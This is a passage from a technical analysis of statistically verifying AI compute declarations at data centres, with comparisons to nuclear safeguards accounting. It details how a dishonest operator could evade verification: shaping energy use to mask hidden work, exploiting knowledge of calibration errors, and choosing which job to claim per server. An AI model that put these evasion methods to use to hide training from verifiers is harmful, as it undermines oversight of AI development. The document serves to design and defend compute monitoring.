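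$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{random}}^2}{T} + \sigma_{\text{systematic}}^2}$$

For 30 days, this gives √(3²/30 + 2²) ≈ 2.07% of peak capacity. Removing all the random error would lower it only to 2%, so the verifier would gain more from better calibration than from more readings.

Nuclear inspectors separate errors in a similar way. *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards* (Burr, Bonner and colleagues) describes a third kind, the short-term systematic error, which stays fixed until someone recalibrates the instrument. It also warns that combining the known sources of error can underestimate the total. For one method of measuring uranium, the random error estimated this way was at most about 1%, but comparisons between operators' and inspectors' measurements showed 2–4%. An AI verifier should therefore run known workloads at the facility and see how far off its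 estimates are.

### From an error to a detection limit

A verifier that accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each month raises an alarm when the residual exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, because an honest operator's residual exceeds that level 5% of the time. This threshold equals 3.4% of the facility's peak capacity.

Hidden work of exactly 3.4% would trigger the alarm only half the time, because errors are as likely to lower the residual as to raise it. To trigger it 95% of the time, the hidden work has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger:

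$$D = (1.645 + 1.645)\,\sigma \approx 3.29\,\sigma$$

This gives 3.29 × 2.07% ≈ 6.8%. The facility's peak capacity over 30 days is 2.6 × 10^25 operations, so *D* is about 1.8 × 10^24.

The detection limit depends on the error rates chosen. *A Neutrino Detector Design for Safeguarding Small Modular Reactors* (2023) aims for 5% false alarms and 10% missed detections, which lowers the multiplier to 2.93. According to Burr and colleagues, nuclear accounting systems raise an alarm at two to three standard deviations. With a threshold of three, the example facility would have a false alarm about once in 740 months instead of once in 20, but the detection limit would rise to 9.6% of capacity.

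Another reason to set the alarm level high is that the verifier has to estimate σ from past data. Burr and colleagues simulated a case with ten pairs of measurements from each of three earlier inspections, and equal random and systematic errors. An alarm level of 1.65 estimated standard deviations had only a 38% chance of keeping the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. Raising that chance to 99% required a level of 2.94.

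### Comparison with training thresholds

The EU's threshold for extra duties is 10^25 operations, and the strictest proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10^24. Rahman writes that California's law SB 53 applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure that a US executive order used for reporting until January 2025. All the thresholds in force depend on what companies report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that none of the EU, the US and the UK has an independent technical way to check those reports.

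The example facility's detection limit of 1.8 × 10^24 operations is too high to enforce the proposed ban. But it is well below the two legal thresholds, and about half of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. The limit depends on the length of the observation, the size of the site and the systematic error. Each row of the table changes only the factors listed in that row.

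| Case | Limit, as a share of peak capacity | Limit, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips, 30 days, 2% systematic error | 6.8% | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| One day | 11.9% | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| Twelve 30-day months, same systematic error throughout | 6.6% | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Twelve 30-day months, new independent systematic error each month | 2.0% | 6.1 × 10^24 |
| 1,000 chips | 6.8% | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| 100,000 chips | 6.8% | 1.8 × 10^25 |
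| 1% systematic error | 3.8% | 9.7 × 10^23 |
| 5% systematic error | 16.5% | 4.3 × 10^24 |

Monitoring for a year hardly lowers the detection limit as a share of capacity, because the systematic error doesn't average out. Measured in operations, the limit grows almost twelvefold, so an operator who spread a run over the year could hide one twice the size of the EU threshold. Recalibrating every month would lower the limit a lot, as long as each calibration is independent of the last.

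The 5% row may be more realistic than the 2% row, because Newkirk and colleagues' power model for H100 servers was off by an average of 5.4% on new workloads.

Chip time is a stronger check than operations here. At 40% utilisation, 1.8 × 10^24 operations take about 1.2 million chip-hours, or 17% of the month's total. Only 100,000 chip-hours were unexplained in the facility's ledger, so the operator would have to pass off the other 1.1 million or so as idle time, repairs or declared jobs.

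A small hidden share may also matter more than its size suggests. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* treats a hidden share of about 5% as the important threshold, because a large fraction of reinforcement-learning computation is inference, which a developer might run on declared chips. The example facility's 30-day detection limit is above that threshold.

### Testing smaller groups of chips

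The engineer's job in March did about 9 × 10^20 operations, roughly a two-thousandth of the facility's monthly detection limit. But it used a sixth of that day's peak capacity on the 64 chips that ran it. The one-day detection limit in the table is 11.9%, so a verifier who tested just those chips on that day would very probably have found the job, assuming the percentage errors are no larger for 64 chips than for 10,000.

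The verifier wouldn't know which chips or which day to check, though. Testing every group of 64 chips every day would take about 4,700 tests a month and, at a 5% false-alarm rate per test, produce around 230 false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm that month to 5%, the verifier would have to raise the alarm threshold from 1.645 to 4.25 standard deviations. The engineer's job would then have about a 64% chance of triggering an alarm. If the engineer had instead used 640 chips for an hour each, the job would have taken up under 2% of each group's daily capacity, and the test would almost certainly have missed it.

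### When the operator chooses the errors

The limit of 3.29 standard deviations assumes that errors don't depend on what the operator wants. This holds if the operator is honest, because declared work is then equally likely to use more or less energy than expected. But a dishonest operator can make declared work use less energy than expected every day and use the difference for hidden work.

Kimpson and colleagues showed that an operator could hide 41% of an A100's 16-bit capacity by comparing pairs of runs that used the same total energy. Both runs in a pair declared the same number of operations, but the honest run multiplied values that need a lot of energy, while the dishonest run multiplied values that need little and used the saved energy for hidden 8-bit work. Every dishonest run passed the energy test. Repeating the test daily for a year wouldn't help the verifier, because the operator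 could do the same each day.

The covert-compute bound β covers this kind of operator. The table shows three of the A100 values multiplied by the example facility's peak capacity. The results are only illustrative, because the facility has H100s and nobody has derived a bound for many chips.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | β | Hidden operations in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
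| Also the clock speed, memory access and energy use of the re-executed work | 0.34 | 8.8 × 10^24 |
| Also that hidden work costs at least as much as the measured transformer blocks, and that chips were in use throughout | 0.059 | 1.5 × 10^24 |

The last value is slightly below the statistical limit of 6.8%, but that doesn't mean the test is more sensitive. Kimpson and colleagues assume a perfect meter, so their bound leaves out the meter errors that the statistical limit includes. A verifier facing a dishonest operator has to allow for meter errors as well as the bound.

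An operator might also learn the direction of the verifier's errors. If it knew that the verifier overestimates the declared work by 2% of peak capacity, it could hide 4.5% of capacity, or about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, with a 5% chance of an alarm, the same chance an honest operator faces. The verifier therefore has good reason to keep its calibration results secret.

With many servers, the operator can also choose which job to claim for each power reading. Baker and colleagues give an example in which one server's measurements fit either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and another's fit either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator does 200 operations on each server but claims only 100 on each, which hides half of its work. They suggest accepting only claims that assign jobs to servers about as efficiently as possible.

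### What nuclear accounting can and can't teach

To find the material unaccounted for, the nuclear counterpart of the residual, inspectors calculate:

beginning inventory + receipts − shipments − ending inventory

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which is the approximate amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, and one inspection goal is to detect a loss of that size within 90 days. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed numbers for these goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines, not requirements.

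The goals are hard to meet at large plants. If a plant handled 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, measured with a standard deviation of 1%, the smallest loss it could reliably detect would be 263 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded in 1990 that the IAEA could not meet its goals at large plutonium plants, according to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*. The example facility has the same difficulty, because the same percentage error can hide more operations at a larger site.

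*Detection of Anomalous Reactor Activity Using Antineutrino Count Rate Evolution* (2010) calculates a limit using the same two error rates as this section. By counting antineutrinos, particles that escape from a working reactor, inspectors could detect a net loss of 73 kilograms of plutonium from the core in 90 days. That is nine times the IAEA's goal. The paper argues that the method could still be useful, because the IAEA's other accounting and surveillance instruments don't meet the goal on their own either.

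The comparison with computing fails in several ways. A kilogram of plutonium stays a kilogram in any chemical form, whereas the energy used per operation depends on the operator's choices. Inspectors who doubt a plutonium balance can also have the plant measure its stock again, but finished operations leave only outputs and records, with no stock to measure.

A nuclear plant's errors also partly cancel over time. If staff overestimate the stock at the end of March by a kilogram, March's balance will be a kilogram too low and April's a kilogram too high. A data center's errors don't cancel this way, because it can't carry unused chip-hours over from one month to the next.

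Finally, a significant quantity is based on how much nuclear material it takes to build a bomb. Training compute thresholds are a weaker guide to danger, and they become outdated quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the EU's threshold is fixed, while the computation used for frontier training has doubled roughly every six months.

### Small residuals that add up

An operator could spread a hidden training run over a year by saving the weights between sessions, just as a thief could take a little plutonium each month. A *sequential test* checks for this by adding each period's evidence to the evidence from earlier periods.

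A common version is the *cumulative sum*. Each month, the verifier takes the residual in standard deviations, subtracts 0.5 and adds the result to a running total, which never goes below zero. The verifier raises an alarm when the total passes 4. Suppose eight months give residuals of 0.9, 1.5, 0.4, 1.6, 1.0, 1.3, 0.8 and 1.2. All eight are below the single-month alarm level of 1.645, but the running total reaches 4.7 in the eighth month and triggers the alarm.

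If the errors are independent from month to month, the sequential test would raise a false alarm against an honest operator about once in 28 years. An operator who hid one standard deviation of work each month, or 5.4 × 10^23 operations at the example facility, would trigger an alarm after a little over eight months on average, and would have hidden around 4.5 × 10^24 operations by then. A single-month test with equally rare false alarms would take about 25 months to detect the same operator.

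A lasting systematic error undermines this test. If the verifier underestimates an honest operator's declared work by 2% every month, the running total grows almost as fast as it would with hidden work. The verifier could instead learn what is normal for the site and look for changes. *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (Yılmaz, Hou and Hero, 2016) takes this approach for uranium enrichment plants. Its algorithm learns patterns from several kinds of data and raises an alarm when new observations differ from them by a statistically significant amount. At a data center, such a test would detect hidden work that started after the learning period, but work already hidden during that period would look normal.

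### What more measurements add

Suppose the verifier estimates the residual once from power readings and once from tensor counters, each with a standard deviation of 2.07%. If their errors are independent, averaging the two estimates lowers the detection limit from 6.8% to 4.8% of capacity. Averaging four such estimates would lower it to 3.4%, or 8.8 × 10^23 operations, just below the proposed ban's threshold.

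Real measurements often share errors. Both estimates subtract the same declared work, for example, so if the verifier's prediction for that work is 2% too low, both residuals are 2% too high. The correlation, ρ, describes how far errors move together, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. For the average of *n* equally good measurements:

$$\sigma_n = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

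| Number of measurements | Limit if ρ = 0 | Limit if ρ = 0.5 | Limit if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| 2 | 4.8% | 5.9% | 6.5% |
| 4 | 3.4% | 5.4% | 6.3% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 4.8% | 6.1% |

If measurement errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of measurements is no more precise than averaging two independent ones. The verifier should therefore look for evidence that can go wrong in different ways. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, network taps, and external sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and the work of intelligence agencies. A power meter's calibration error doesn't affect an employee's report of a secret training run, although a small, loyal team might keep the run secret from everyone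 else.

Using each layer as a separate alarm increases the overall false-alarm rate. Six independent layers, each with a 5% monthly false-alarm rate, would together produce at least one false alarm in 26% of months.

### From an alarm to an inspection

Most alarms could be false even with a good test. Suppose one site in a hundred hides work at the detection limit in a given month. Of 10,000 sites, 95 would raise true alarms and 495 would raise false ones, so 16% of the alarms would come from hidden work. The neutrino paper similarly says that an alarm at a reactor should not be the only evidence of diversion and that 30 days would leave time for further inspections.

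The easiest response is to check the arithmetic. Suppose the example facility's residual is 8.0% of peak capacity, above the alarm level of 3.4%. The verifier discovers that it converted the tensor readings for customer requests as if the requests had run in 8-bit format, when they had run in 16-bit, and so counted 5.4 × 10^23 operations too many.

Next, the verifier requests records that might explain the rest. Routine nuclear inspections may include a similar step, checking information on the possible causes of material unaccounted for, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary. In this invented case, restart records and hardware error logs show that repeated training steps account for another 6 × 10^23 operations. The operator also says that it cancelled some experiments and left them out of the log. The verifier re-executes a random sample of steps from those experiments and gets matching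 weights.

| Stage | Operations explained | Residual left |
|---|---|---|
| First comparison | None | 8.0% |
| Recalculation | 5.4 × 10^23 | 5.9% |
| Records of repeated steps | 6 × 10^23 | 3.6% |
| Re-executed experiments | 3 × 10^23 | 2.4% |

The residual of 2.4% is now below the alarm level, but it still amounts to 6.3 × 10^23 operations, about twice what training GPT-3 took. Allowing for error, the verifier can be 95% confident only that hidden work was below 5.9% of capacity. An operator hiding work needs to explain only enough of the residual to get below the alarm level, so the verifier should keep checking the largest remaining items after that.

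If the re-executed weights had not matched, the residual would have stayed at 3.6% and an inspection would have been reasonable. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors temporarily sample more chips and jobs, and interview more randomly chosen staff, at the suspect site. In the example, inspectors could also recount the chips, examine the seals on the meters and run a known workload to test the calibration. Baker and colleagues note that when findings are ambiguous, the IAEA often has a plant's entire stock measured again, which is slow and expensive. They expect the cost of such investigations to encourage operators to keep careful records.

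If ordinary access isn't enough, the IAEA can, after consulting the state, carry out a special inspection, which may cover information or places that routine inspections don't. An AI agreement would need a similar procedure, and probably deadlines, since the example facility could do another 8.6 × 10^23 operations each day the talks lasted. Shutting down the chips during the investigation would remove that risk, but an honest operator would lose 240,000 chip-hours a day over a possible calibration error.
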